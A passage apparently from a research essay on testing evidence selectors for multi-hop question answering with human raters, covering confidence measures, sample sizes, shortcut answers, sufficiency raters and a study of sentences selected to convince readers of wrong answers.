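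Goyal and colleagues analysed responses from 95 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Each person judged the model's answers to ten questions in one of four conditions. They said whether they agreed with each answer and rated their confidence in that judgement on a five-point scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The model was right on seven questions and wrong on three, and participants read in the instructions that it was 70 percent accurate.

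| | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 61% | 47% |
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in right judgements (1–5) | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| Confidence in wrong judgements (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.89 |

Background helped people reject wrong answers ($p = 0.01$), though they still accepted almost half of them. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 70 percent of the time, so accuracies of 73 and 77 percent are not impressive. The difference between those two accuracies was not significant.

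Confidence rose in both right and wrong judgements. Goyal and colleagues call this increase significant, but neither $p$-value (0.08 and 0.03) meets their threshold of 0.01, which corrects for the number of tests. The paper also gives two figures for confidence in wrong judgements without background, 3.55 in this comparison and 3.37 in another. I treat the increase as likely rather than established.

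People with background were surer of their mistakes but somewhat better at telling them from their correct judgements. The gap between confidence in right and wrong judgements grew from 0.42 to 0.70 standard deviations. It is impossible to determine from a five-step scale whether their calibration got better or worse.

In a further condition, the background was sometimes a paragraph on a related subject that did not help. Average confidence with these paragraphs was 3.67 in right judgements and 3.16 in wrong ones, compared with 4.12 and 3.70 with useful background in the same condition. So people responded to whether the text was useful, which the 2019 test could not show because all of its evidence was meant to be good. Highlighting the supporting facts made almost no difference. People still agreed with 46 percent of the wrong answers, and their confidence in wrong judgements was 3.86.

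### Longer explanations

People can also become more confident without learning anything useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The experiments, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia. These models are now old, but the results that matter here are about people.

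With the models' ordinary explanations, people's ratings had an AUC of about 0.6, well below the 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues probably contributed to this by sampling questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in many on which the models were unsure. The two models got only 55 and 50 percent of the questions right.

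A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third version, about nine words long, had no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in the model's answer after a short explanation than after the bare sentence, and more confident still after a long one. Yet the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

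For the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51 percent of the time and the model was right 52 percent of the time. With PaLM 2, they were right 45 percent of the time and the model 47 percent. People chose the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

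Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset, but people's own answers were no more accurate, because they did not know enough to correct the model. An evidence-only test should report both how well people's confidence tracks correctness and how accurate their answers are, because the first can improve without the second.

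Sentences copied from Wikipedia aren't written to argue for an answer, so length may affect confidence less for selected evidence than for explanations. It could still distort a comparison between a selector that picks two sentences and one that picks four. Researchers could check this by padding the shorter selection with sentences that don't bear on the answer and seeing whether confidence rises. People may also grow more confident when all the evidence they see points in one direction.

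### How many answers a comparison needs

In the 2019 test, 66 percent of the 50 answers from the supporting facts were "quite confident", against 74 percent from the extracted chains. Suppose those were the true rates, and a researcher wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent answers needed for each evidence set is about

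$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.74 \times 0.26\bigr]}{(0.74 - 0.66)^2} \approx 510.$$

With 50 answers per set, the chance of detecting it is only about 14 percent.

If ten workers each answer the same 50 questions, the resulting 500 answers carry less information than 500 independent ones, because answers to the same question resemble each other. If $m$ workers answer each question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two workers' answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the effective number is about 180. Adding workers helps less and less, and with 50 questions and the same $\rho$, the effective number can never exceed 250.

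This calculation applies if each evidence set has its own questions. Using the same questions for both sets is better, because a hard question then lowers confidence with both, and much of its effect cancels out. Suppose each question gets one answer per set, and the two answers differ in confidence on 20 percent of questions, 14 percent in one direction and 6 percent in the other. The difference is again 8 points, but about 240 questions are now enough, which means 480 answers instead of more than 1,000.

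One person can't answer the same question with two different sets of evidence, since they would remember the first set. Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed each person a given question only once. Across people, they paired each question about equally often with each style of explanation. An evidence-only test could assign its evidence sets in the same way.

Answers from the same person are also related, because some people are confident about everything. Goyal and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline for each participant, and their conclusions did not change. They collected only one answer to each question per condition. A study that collects more should also estimate a separate baseline for each question.

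### Differences between raters

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how differently people can use the same scale. Eight crowdworkers, recruited through four rounds of qualification, rated how complete various answers to questions about news articles were. For one language model's answers, one worker chose "complete" 69 percent of the time and another 43 percent.

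There is no reason to expect people to agree more on what "quite confident" means than these workers did on completeness, though the workers did not judge exactly the same answers. Their written reasons were often more alike than their ratings, so Wadhwa and colleagues had a language model read each rating with its reason and assign a score from 0 to 100. This improved agreement where workers had found answers incomplete.

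In a small evidence-only test, a few lenient raters in one group could easily produce a difference of 8 points. Having each person work with every evidence set, on different questions, largely prevents this. Discrimination is also best computed separately for each person, as Steyvers and colleagues did, because it is meant to measure how well people can tell their own good answers from their bad ones. An AUC pooled across people may be high only because the confident people knew more than the hesitant ones.

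### Careless workers and chatbots

Researchers often use attention checks to find people who aren't reading. Goyal and colleagues twice asked participants what they had just answered or how confident they had been, and dropped the one person who failed both times. Such a check removes careless people but keeps those whom the evidence misled, whereas keeping the best of three answers, as Chen and colleagues did, removes both.

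Attention checks do little to catch people who use a chatbot, because language models pass them easily. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys in mid-2025 and looked for signs, such as copying and pasting, that answers were written with a language model. They flagged fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which the 2019 test used. They could not confirm individual cases.

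Estimates vary with what researchers count. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for software agents that fill in surveys on their own. Their tests flagged 41 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents and 6 percent on Prolific, but also 2.4 percent of people who took the survey in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* puts agents at 11 to 16 percent on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent elsewhere, and finds that differences in quality between human participants matter several times more. Two of its authors work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

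The most direct evidence on AI use by Prolific workers is reassuring. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with 712,930 of their submissions and found that ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of them. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of these cases. The true rate could be higher because most of the workers also used other chatbots. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so asking for a short answer and a confidence rating does not prevent AI use.

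The 2019 test was run before workers could use today's chatbots, but these would be a serious problem for anyone repeating it now on Mechanical Turk (which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026). A chatbot can often answer a question about a Wikipedia article without the selected evidence, so workers who used one would do about equally well with good and bad selections. Suppose these workers made up 40 percent of the sample and were "quite confident" 70 percent of the time regardless of the evidence. A true difference of 8 points among the other workers would then shrink to 4.8 points in the whole sample, and detecting it would take about 1,400 independent answers per evidence set instead of 500.

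## Whether the answer rests on the evidence shown

Confident, correct answers count in favour of the selected evidence only if people got the answers from it. Someone who already knows that Shirley Temple was Chief of Protocol can answer the Corliss Archer question whichever three sentences are shown. A person who has never heard of her may also answer correctly, by noticing that only one person in the sentences held a government position.

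### Entailment, reasonable conclusions and lucky guesses

Evidence entails an answer if the answer must be true whenever the evidence is true. The three sentences about *Kiss and Tell* and Temple's career entail "Chief of Protocol", but they also entail "ambassador to Ghana", so a person may not give the reference answer even when the evidence entails it.

People usually accept evidence that falls short of entailing the answer. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, count a chain as valid if "a person would reasonably conclude" the answer from it. The weaker chain through the 1949 sequel arguably meets this standard, but it relies on background knowledge about films, and people with different knowledge may disagree about whether the conclusion is reasonable.

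Sometimes the evidence doesn't support the answer but leaves only one candidate of the right type. Suppose a selection contains only the sentence about Temple's posts, which doesn't connect her with the film. The question asks for a government position, the sentence mentions some, and participants have reason to assume that the researchers are showing them something useful. "Chief of Protocol" is then a sensible guess, and it happens to be right. Participants would have had the same reasons to give that answer if the question had asked about the star of a different film.

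An evidence-only test can record a right answer and a rating of "quite confident" in each of these cases.

### Answering with a needed paragraph missing

In 2019, Min and colleagues measured how well people answer questions when part of the evidence is missing. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 "bridge" questions from HotpotQA, in which a shared name links one article to another. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored an F1 of 87.37. Another group saw nine, without one of the two paragraphs supposedly needed to answer the question, and scored 82.06.

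To find out what makes such questions answerable in one step, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type | Share | Example | What a reader can do with one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | Not enough, because the text mentions several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? | Pick the only actress with a government position |
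| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | Find the company's only founder and ignore the rest |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison's album *Shut Up, Make Love* come out? | Read the answer in one sentence |

The other 4 percent had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

The Corliss Archer question is a case of weak distractors, since a reader can answer it without the film. Chen and colleagues present it as a success for their selector, which found all three sentences in the right order. The chain is good evidence, but a right answer here does not indicate that a person used it.

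People did better than these categories suggest. If the whole loss of 5.3 points came from the 27 percent of questions that need both paragraphs, people lost about 20 points on those questions and still scored around 68. Some may have guessed between two or three cities, and graduate students may know where a university is. The estimate is rough because the shares and the scores come from samples of different sizes, and different people saw the two versions. Min and colleagues report no confidence ratings, so we don't know whether people noticed that something was missing.

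Unlike weak distractors, redundant evidence can justify confidence in an answer drawn from only part of the evidence. If Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, a sentence naming him settles the question. This may partly explain why the shortest-path chains, which often had just one sentence, served people about as well as the supporting facts in the 2019 test. Some comparison questions also need only one article. For example, reading about either writer is enough to answer "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" Min and colleagues' automatic rules put 17 percent of comparison questions in this group.

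### Fewer sentences, fewer candidates

The strength of the distractors depends on the text around the answer. Wikipedia covers many actresses who held government positions, so someone searching all of it would need the film to identify the right one. A selection of two or three sentences will rarely mention more than one such actress.

Min and colleagues found the same dependence in a model. It read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine two of them, yet it scored 67.08 with the usual ten paragraphs. With the two needed paragraphs among 500 others, it scored 53.12. The score fell to 46.84 when the distractors were the eight paragraphs that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. Training on such distractors raised the score to 60.10, so harder distractors did not remove the shortcuts entirely.

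The model also needed little of the question. It still scored 52.13 when Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting with the question word. The Corliss Archer question then becomes "What government position was held", which a reader could answer from the sentence about Temple's career.

Selection can even turn a true multi-hop question into an easy guess. Suppose the full text gives the cities of four universities, and a reader can't tell which one employed Hefferline. A guess will be right one time in four. If the selected evidence mentions only one university, the reader will name its city, and will be right whenever the selector picked the right university. If the selector is right 80 percent of the time, the reader will score 80 percent without knowing where Hefferline worked. The reader will also be as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones, because a sentence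 about the wrong university looks just as convincing.

### Answering without the text

A person or a model may not need evidence to answer a question correctly. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that saw only the question and a list of possible answers. It chose correctly 59.70 percent of the time on WikiHop, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.00 and 64.80 percent. One of their examples asks for a person's employer, and only one of the candidates, a Mexican university, could be an employer.

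HotpotQA has no list of candidate answers, so Chen and Durrett made one by adding nine random names from the text to the right answer. The model without the text scored 68.01 percent, while two models trained on the same lists with the text scored 70.01 and 68.75 percent. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that random candidates make the task easier than a carefully built list would. Adding more random candidates lowered all the scores, but the model without the text still scored about as well as the others.

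People may not do as well. The model had learned from tens of thousands of similar questions which kinds of answer tend to be right. A crowdworker who sees a few questions has no such training, but does know more about the world. An evidence-only test also asks for a free answer, though two short sentences often contain so few names, dates and places that they work much like a list of candidates.

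Chen and Durrett also tested how often a model can find the sentence containing the answer if it scores each sentence separately. Their better model found it for 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions and 66.1 percent of WikiHop questions. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is supposed to go from the family to The Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi already shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question. A person who saw only that sentence would probably answer "Delhi" with justified confidence.

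### Four control conditions

To separate these explanations, an evidence-only test needs the three controls missing from the 2019 test and a fourth, in which one link is removed from the evidence:

| What people see | Example for the Corliss Archer question | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The question alone | People knew the answer or guessed it from the wording |
| Random sentences of equal length | Any three sentences from the ten paragraphs | Any text on the subject makes people confident |
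| Evidence with one link removed | The two sentences about Temple and an irrelevant one in place of the film | People picked the only candidate of the right type |
| Full text | All ten paragraphs | People were confident because the selection left out competing answers |

The version with one link removed matters most for multi-hop questions. Suppose 74 percent of people are "quite confident" with the intact chain and 70 percent are when the sentence about the film is removed. That link then accounts for only 4 of the 74 points, and most of the confidence comes from something else. If removing the link lowers accuracy but not confidence, confidence is misleading in that case.

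Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, ran this kind of control on models. For a question that needs two paragraphs, they had the model answer twice, each time with a different one removed, and kept the answer it gave with higher confidence. A model that answers correctly this way never had both paragraphs at once, so it can't have combined them. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA and lost only 17.5 points under this procedure. A much simpler model from 2018 lost about as many, so most of XLNet's higher score came from better shortcuts.

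In a related test, Trivedi and colleagues had models recognise whether a needed paragraph was missing. Models could have detected this from the shorter text alone, so they also removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version. A study with people needs the same precaution, since anyone who sees three sentences for most questions will become suspicious when shown only two.

Removing a link doesn't always make the evidence insufficient. In Min and colleagues' sample, about a third of bridge questions had redundant evidence or needed only one step, so people would be right to stay confident on those questions. Someone therefore has to read the shortened evidence and judge whether it is still enough to answer the question. HotpotQA's supporting facts don't reliably show which sentence to remove. Trivedi and colleagues found these sentence markings too noisy for this purpose, so they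 worked with whole paragraphs.

Random sentences can also contain the answer by chance. In Chen and Durrett's data, a random HotpotQA sentence contains it 5.4 percent of the time, so three sentences will include it for roughly 15 percent of questions. Sentences retrieved by a search program are worse controls. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined texts that should have been useless because they lacked all the marked evidence. At least 1.6 percent of the texts found by a simple search still contained the needed information, as did at least 16.4 percent of those found by a better search.

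Random sentences are too easy to be the only control. People will probably notice that they don't answer the question, but may not notice when the evidence is missing one step. A large drop in confidence with random sentences is therefore little evidence that people would catch a selector that skips a step. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about fact-checking models, that what a model shows by recognising insufficient evidence depends on how researchers built that evidence.

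The choice of questions also matters. *MuSiQue* (2021) introduced a multi-hop dataset designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts. To compare it with HotpotQA and another dataset, the paper mixed 125 questions from each and gave them to the same workers in the same interface. An evidence-only test could do the same. If people are equally confident with a link removed on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, weak distractors in HotpotQA do not fully explain that confidence.

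### Asking people whether the evidence is enough

Jhamtani and Clark asked people directly whether the evidence was enough to support an answer, using QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A search program assembled up to ten two-sentence chains for each correct answer, mainly by looking for shared words, which gave 98,780 chains for 9,980 questions. For each chain, three crowdworkers saw the question, the correct answer and the two sentences, and said whether the sentences together made a reasonable case for the answer, one was enough alone, or something was missing.

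Only about 26 percent of the chains passed, even though all of them were for correct answers and shared words with the question. One chain that failed was for the question "How is limestone formed?" and the answer "deposition". One of its sentences describes limestone as rock formed by calcite, and the other describes sedimentary rocks as formed by deposition, but neither identifies limestone as sedimentary. In an evidence-only test, many people would still answer "deposition", either because they know that limestone is sedimentary or because the word fits, and their answer would count in favour of a chain that these workers were told to reject.

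Agreement was modest, with two workers giving the same yes-or-no verdict 74 percent of the time and a kappa of 0.37. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the standard itself, because what people find reasonable depends on what they know. Jhamtani and Clark discuss the pattern "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y". Annotators might accept it for cells, nuclei and proteins because they already believe the conclusion, yet reject it for smog, ozone and particulates, although the conclusion doesn't follow logically in either case.

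Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, got much better agreement (a kappa of 0.81) by asking a narrower question. They took claims with good evidence, deleted a sentence or phrase from the evidence, and asked crowdworkers whether the rest was still enough to check the claim. For example, "Diveroli was sentenced to four years in federal prison" still confirms that he was sentenced to prison without the number. Workers who know what is missing only have to decide whether it mattered, which is easier than judging a chain from scratch. Even so, their main difficulty in the qualification test was avoiding the use of common knowledge.

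Atanasova and colleagues chose the deletions partly by how three fact-checking models reacted. In 1,000 cases where all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, crowdworkers judged it insufficient 430 times. In another 1,000 where all three treated it as insufficient, crowdworkers agreed 972 times. The models, which date from around 2019, therefore erred mostly by accepting insufficient evidence. They did worst on claims that required evidence from several articles. When a whole sentence was deleted from that evidence, crowdworkers judged the rest insufficient in 156 of the 200 cases the models had accepted.

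Both studies showed workers the answer or claim in advance. This makes the task easier to explain, but workers then know what the evidence is supposed to support. Jhamtani and Clark also let them consult the web. The labels from both studies are therefore better for judging whether sentences support a known answer than whether a person could have found that answer.

### Automatic sufficiency raters

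Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, removed the need to know the right answer when judging whether a text is sufficient for a question. They define a text as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it, even if that answer is wrong. A working system needs such a definition because it has no reference answer.

The definition is looser than entailment but still requires the text to determine the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the one in Texas, but it is enough if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. A text that contains several plausible answers must also give some way of telling them apart. On a strict reading, the three Temple sentences fail this condition, because they list three government positions and the question asks for one. A person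 could reasonably mark them insufficient and still be certain that "Chief of Protocol" is a correct answer.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions with their texts by hand and compared several automatic methods with these labels:

| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one example | No | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
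| A model trained to detect entailment | Yes | 82.6% |
| Checking whether the text contains the answer | Yes | 80.9% |

Simply checking whether a text contains the reference answer worked fairly well, but the check can reject a text that supports a good answer in different words, or accept one that mentions the right answer without supporting it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 texts that all contained the reference answer. The annotator found 88 percent sufficient, 8 percent borderline and 4 percent insufficient. These texts came from passages already marked as relevant, so the insufficient share could be much higher for sentences from an imperfect selector.

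Gemini was tested on only 115 cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 87 and 96 percent. The cases also came from four datasets that did not include HotpotQA or MuSiQue, the two multi-hop datasets on which Joren and colleagues then used the rater. On MuSiQue, the rater labelled 55.4 percent of the texts insufficient, although the questions came from the part of the dataset meant to be answerable from the texts. Either many of those texts leave gaps, or the rater is less reliable when it has to follow several steps, and its 93 percent accuracy on the other datasets is not enough to tell which.

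Language models are now commonly used to rate whether evidence is sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) runs Joren and colleagues' published instructions on GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The instructions in *S2G-RAG* (2026) tell the rater to ignore outside knowledge and list what is missing. Raters' agreement with people varies. In *SkillPager* (2026), which judges whether selected instructions are enough to carry out a task, the rater agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of 96 cases. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) doesn't use model raters and instead treats evidence as sufficient if it includes a complete set that annotators had marked. This method is more transparent, but it repeats the annotators' mistakes and misses other evidence that would support the same answer.

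Joren and colleagues also found that language models correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient text. They attribute most of this to what the models had learned in training, but many correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without any text. Some of the remaining questions had only two possible answers. For others, the text gave some of the necessary facts and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model has to supply the role itself. People can fill gaps in the same way, and would then be right to feel confident even though the evidence is incomplete.

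Models also declined to answer less often when they were given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without text and 52 percent with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the text often contained the answer. But the models still answered many questions wrongly when the text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text raises the models' confidence. These models are from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

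### Confidence as the evidence grows

More recent experiments have tracked confidence as evidence is added. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, used MuSiQue questions that need three paragraphs and tested models with none, one, two and all three. They replaced missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones to keep the length the same at every stage except the one with no evidence. At each stage, they sampled ten answers to estimate how often the model succeeded, and separately measured its readiness to answer as a probability.

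This readiness rose with every useful paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. With the first two of three paragraphs in a chain, it was 0.71, but the model was right only 6 percent of the time. After the model was trained on its own success rates, its readiness at this stage was 0.16, and it rose only when the last paragraph arrived. In a medical example, the untrained model's readiness was 0.96 from a newborn's history alone, when it named the right disease in two of ten attempts. With an X-ray, it was right in four of ten and its readiness was 0.99. A biopsy settled the diagnosis and raised correct answers to ten of ten, but readiness rose only to 1.00.

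Li and colleagues define sufficiency as this success rate, so the same text can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. This definition is useful for deciding whether to answer now or look for more evidence, but it doesn't require the text itself to support the answer. If a model can answer from what it learned about Temple's career in training, the question alone counts as "sufficient", which is the wrong result for judging an explanation.

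Their analysis of errors does carry over to people. Let $c_{is}$ be the average confidence on question $i$ with evidence $s$, let $p_{is}$ be the actual success rate, and let $d_{is} = c_{is} - p_{is}$ be the gap between them. If each question has the same number $m$ of evidence versions, the average squared gap splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_{is}^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\bar d_i^{\,2}\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}(d_{is}-\bar d_i)^2\Bigr],$$

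where $\bar d_i$ is the average gap for question $i$. One part measures whether confidence is right for the question overall, and the other whether it moves with the evidence.

Suppose people succeed 10 percent of the time without evidence, 20 percent with a link removed and 90 percent with the full chain, and are 40 percent confident each time. Their average success rate is also 40 percent, so they are perfectly calibrated over the three versions and the first part is zero. The second part is 0.127, because their confidence stays the same while their success rate changes with the evidence. A test with only one version of the evidence per question can't detect this failure, but having other people answer the same questions with a link removed would reveal it.

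### Sufficiency judgements and confidence ratings

Asking "Do these sentences settle the answer?" measures the quality of the evidence more directly than asking "How sure are you?". Someone who knows Temple's career can be certain of the answer and still report that nothing in the sentences connects her with the film. When people are confident but report insufficient evidence, their answers should not count in favour of the selector. Asking both questions also reveals when someone accepts that the sentences contain everything necessary but finds them so hard to follow that they doubt their own answer.

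Sufficiency judgements can't fully replace confidence ratings. They don't measure how sure a user will feel, which determines whether the user acts on the answer or checks it. Both measures can also fail in the same way, because someone who overlooks a missing step will call the evidence sufficient and feel confident. And evidence that is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense can still lead to a wrong answer, so correctness has to be checked separately.

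Joren and colleagues have some evidence that the two measures complement each other, at least in models. They used a rater's sufficiency label together with a model's own confidence to decide which questions the model should answer. This worked at least as well as using confidence alone. Adding the label raised one model's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 points when it answered only the questions with the highest confidence, but it did not help the same model on MuSiQue, where its answers were rarely right.

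In an evidence-only test, people could first answer and rate their confidence, then say whether the sentences settle the question and, if not, what is missing. This order keeps the question about gaps from lowering the confidence rating. Naming the gap also makes the judgement easier to check. If someone writes "nothing says who played Corliss Archer", a researcher can read the sentences and see whether that is true. An automatic rater could pick out doubtful selections from thousands for people to read, but researchers would still have to compare its labels with human judgements on the same kind of multi-hop question.

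## Evidence selected to convince a reader

Removing a sentence from good evidence tests whether people notice a gap. A harder test is to have a selector look for the most convincing sentence for a wrong answer. If people's confidence is a sign of good evidence, that search should usually fail. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran such a search in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, in the same year as Chen and colleagues' test. Their aim, though, was to find the strongest evidence for any given answer, so that people and models could answer questions while reading less.

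### One agent for each answer

The multiple-choice questions come from RACE, which gives four options per question, and DREAM, a similar set of English exam questions about dialogues, which gives three. Teachers wrote the wrong options to be tempting, and this probably matters a good deal. When Perez and colleagues first tried their method on SQuAD, which has no such options, they could find convincing sentences only for the right answer.

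The method starts with a judge model, which learns to answer questions from the full passage. Each option then gets an evidence agent, a program that looks for the sentence most likely to make the judge model choose that option, right or wrong. For option $a_i$, the agent picks

$$e_i = \arg\max_{s \in S}\; p(a_i \mid s, q, A),$$

where $S$ is the set of sentences in the passage, $q$ the question and $A$ the list of options. The probability $p$ comes from the judge model when it receives the single sentence $s$ in place of the passage. An agent that may pick more than one sentence keeps the first and adds whichever sentence then gives the highest probability. This can miss sentences that are convincing only together, like those for the Corliss Archer question.

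Perez and colleagues used several judge models. The simplest choose the option whose wording most resembles the text. Two of these use TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight, and another uses fastText, which also treats related words as similar. The stronger judges are two sizes of BERT. With full passages, the word-matching models answered 30 to 33 percent of RACE questions correctly, little better than guessing, while the larger BERT answered 69.4 percent correctly.

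A search agent runs the judge model on every sentence and picks the one that gives its answer option the highest probability. A learned agent is a BERT model trained to predict the judge's output, so it can pick a sentence without running the judge. One version predicts which sentence the search agent would choose, another predicts the probability the judge would give the option, and a third predicts the change in that probability. Training them doesn't require the right answers, because they learn from the judge's output.

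A learned agent only approximates the search, but the sentences it selects can convince people more often. Because the search tries every sentence, it also finds some that sway the judge model without supporting the answer. For a RACE question about the former name of Yueyang Tower, the search found one sentence that moved the model to "Xianmei Tower" and another that moved it to "Sanzui Tower", although neither was evidence for that name. A learned agent is less likely to predict these accidental effects. On RACE, people chose the agent's option 42.0 percent of the time with sentences from the agent that predicts probabilities, and 38.4 percent with sentences from a search on the same judge model. On DREAM, which has far less training data, the two methods did about equally well.

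### One sentence for a right or a wrong answer

For the human test, Perez and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a question, its options and one sentence that an agent had picked to support a target option. Five workers answered each question-target pair, giving 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. Perez and colleagues screened the workers, paid a bonus for above-average accuracy and dropped people who answered implausibly fast. They averaged all the remaining answers instead of keeping the best one.

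For comparison, three annotators chose the sentence they thought best supported each option. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target.

| Who or what chose the sentence | RACE, right target | RACE, wrong target | RACE, $d'$ | DREAM, right target | DREAM, wrong target | DREAM, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5 | 15.8 | 1.07 | 43.3 | 28.4 | 0.40 |
| Human annotators | 75.1 | 30.4 | 1.19 | 84.9 | 33.5 | 1.46 |
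| Search with fastText | 74.2 | 24.7 | 1.33 | 75.6 | 24.5 | 1.38 |
| Search with the larger BERT | 71.0 | 29.9 | 1.08 | 79.4 | 38.7 | 1.11 |
| Learned agent predicting probability | 74.6 | 31.1 | 1.15 | 77.3 | 36.3 | 1.10 |

A single sentence selected by the learned agent raised the rate at which people chose a wrong answer on RACE from 15.8 to 31.1 percent. Sentences that annotators selected as the best support for a wrong answer had about the same effect (30.4 percent). The paper does not report how often people who saw such a sentence still chose the right answer.

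Perez and colleagues emphasize that the agents support right answers more easily. On RACE, people who saw an agent's sentence chose right targets more than twice as often as wrong ones (74.6 against 31.1 percent), but people who saw no sentence chose right targets more than three times as often as wrong ones. Many of these questions can be partly answered from their wording. One asks which statement about deserts is not true, and the right option is "There aren't any living things in the deserts". Sweeping statements like this are often false, so a reader can guess the answer without the passage.

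The $d'$ columns, calculated from the percentages, allow for this. They use a measure from signal detection theory that separates how well people tell right targets from wrong ones from how willing they are to choose a target at all. If people choose a share $H$ of the right targets and a share $F$ of the wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Zero means that people choose right and wrong targets equally often. On RACE, the learned agent's sentences raised $d'$ only from 1.07 to 1.15. People became much more willing to choose the target but hardly better at telling whether it was right. On DREAM, $d'$ rose from 0.40 to 1.10. With 100 questions per dataset, a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance, but the rise on DREAM is too large for that.

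On DREAM, the selected sentences were more convincing for true answers than for false ones, so reading one helped people tell which option was right. On RACE, they worked about equally well for both, after adjusting for the true answers' initial advantage. Part of the reason may be that people were less able to guess the answers on DREAM, so a sentence supporting the true answer could help them more.

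Suppose a system picks the right option 70 percent of the time, and its wrong options are no more tempting than the average wrong option in the test. On RACE, showing people an evidence sentence would raise their agreement with the system from 41 to 62 percent of questions, and the share of those agreements that are wrong would rise from 11 to 15 percent. On DREAM, agreement would rise from 39 to 65 percent, but the wrong share would fall from 22 to 17 percent.

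### Stronger selectors and wrong answers

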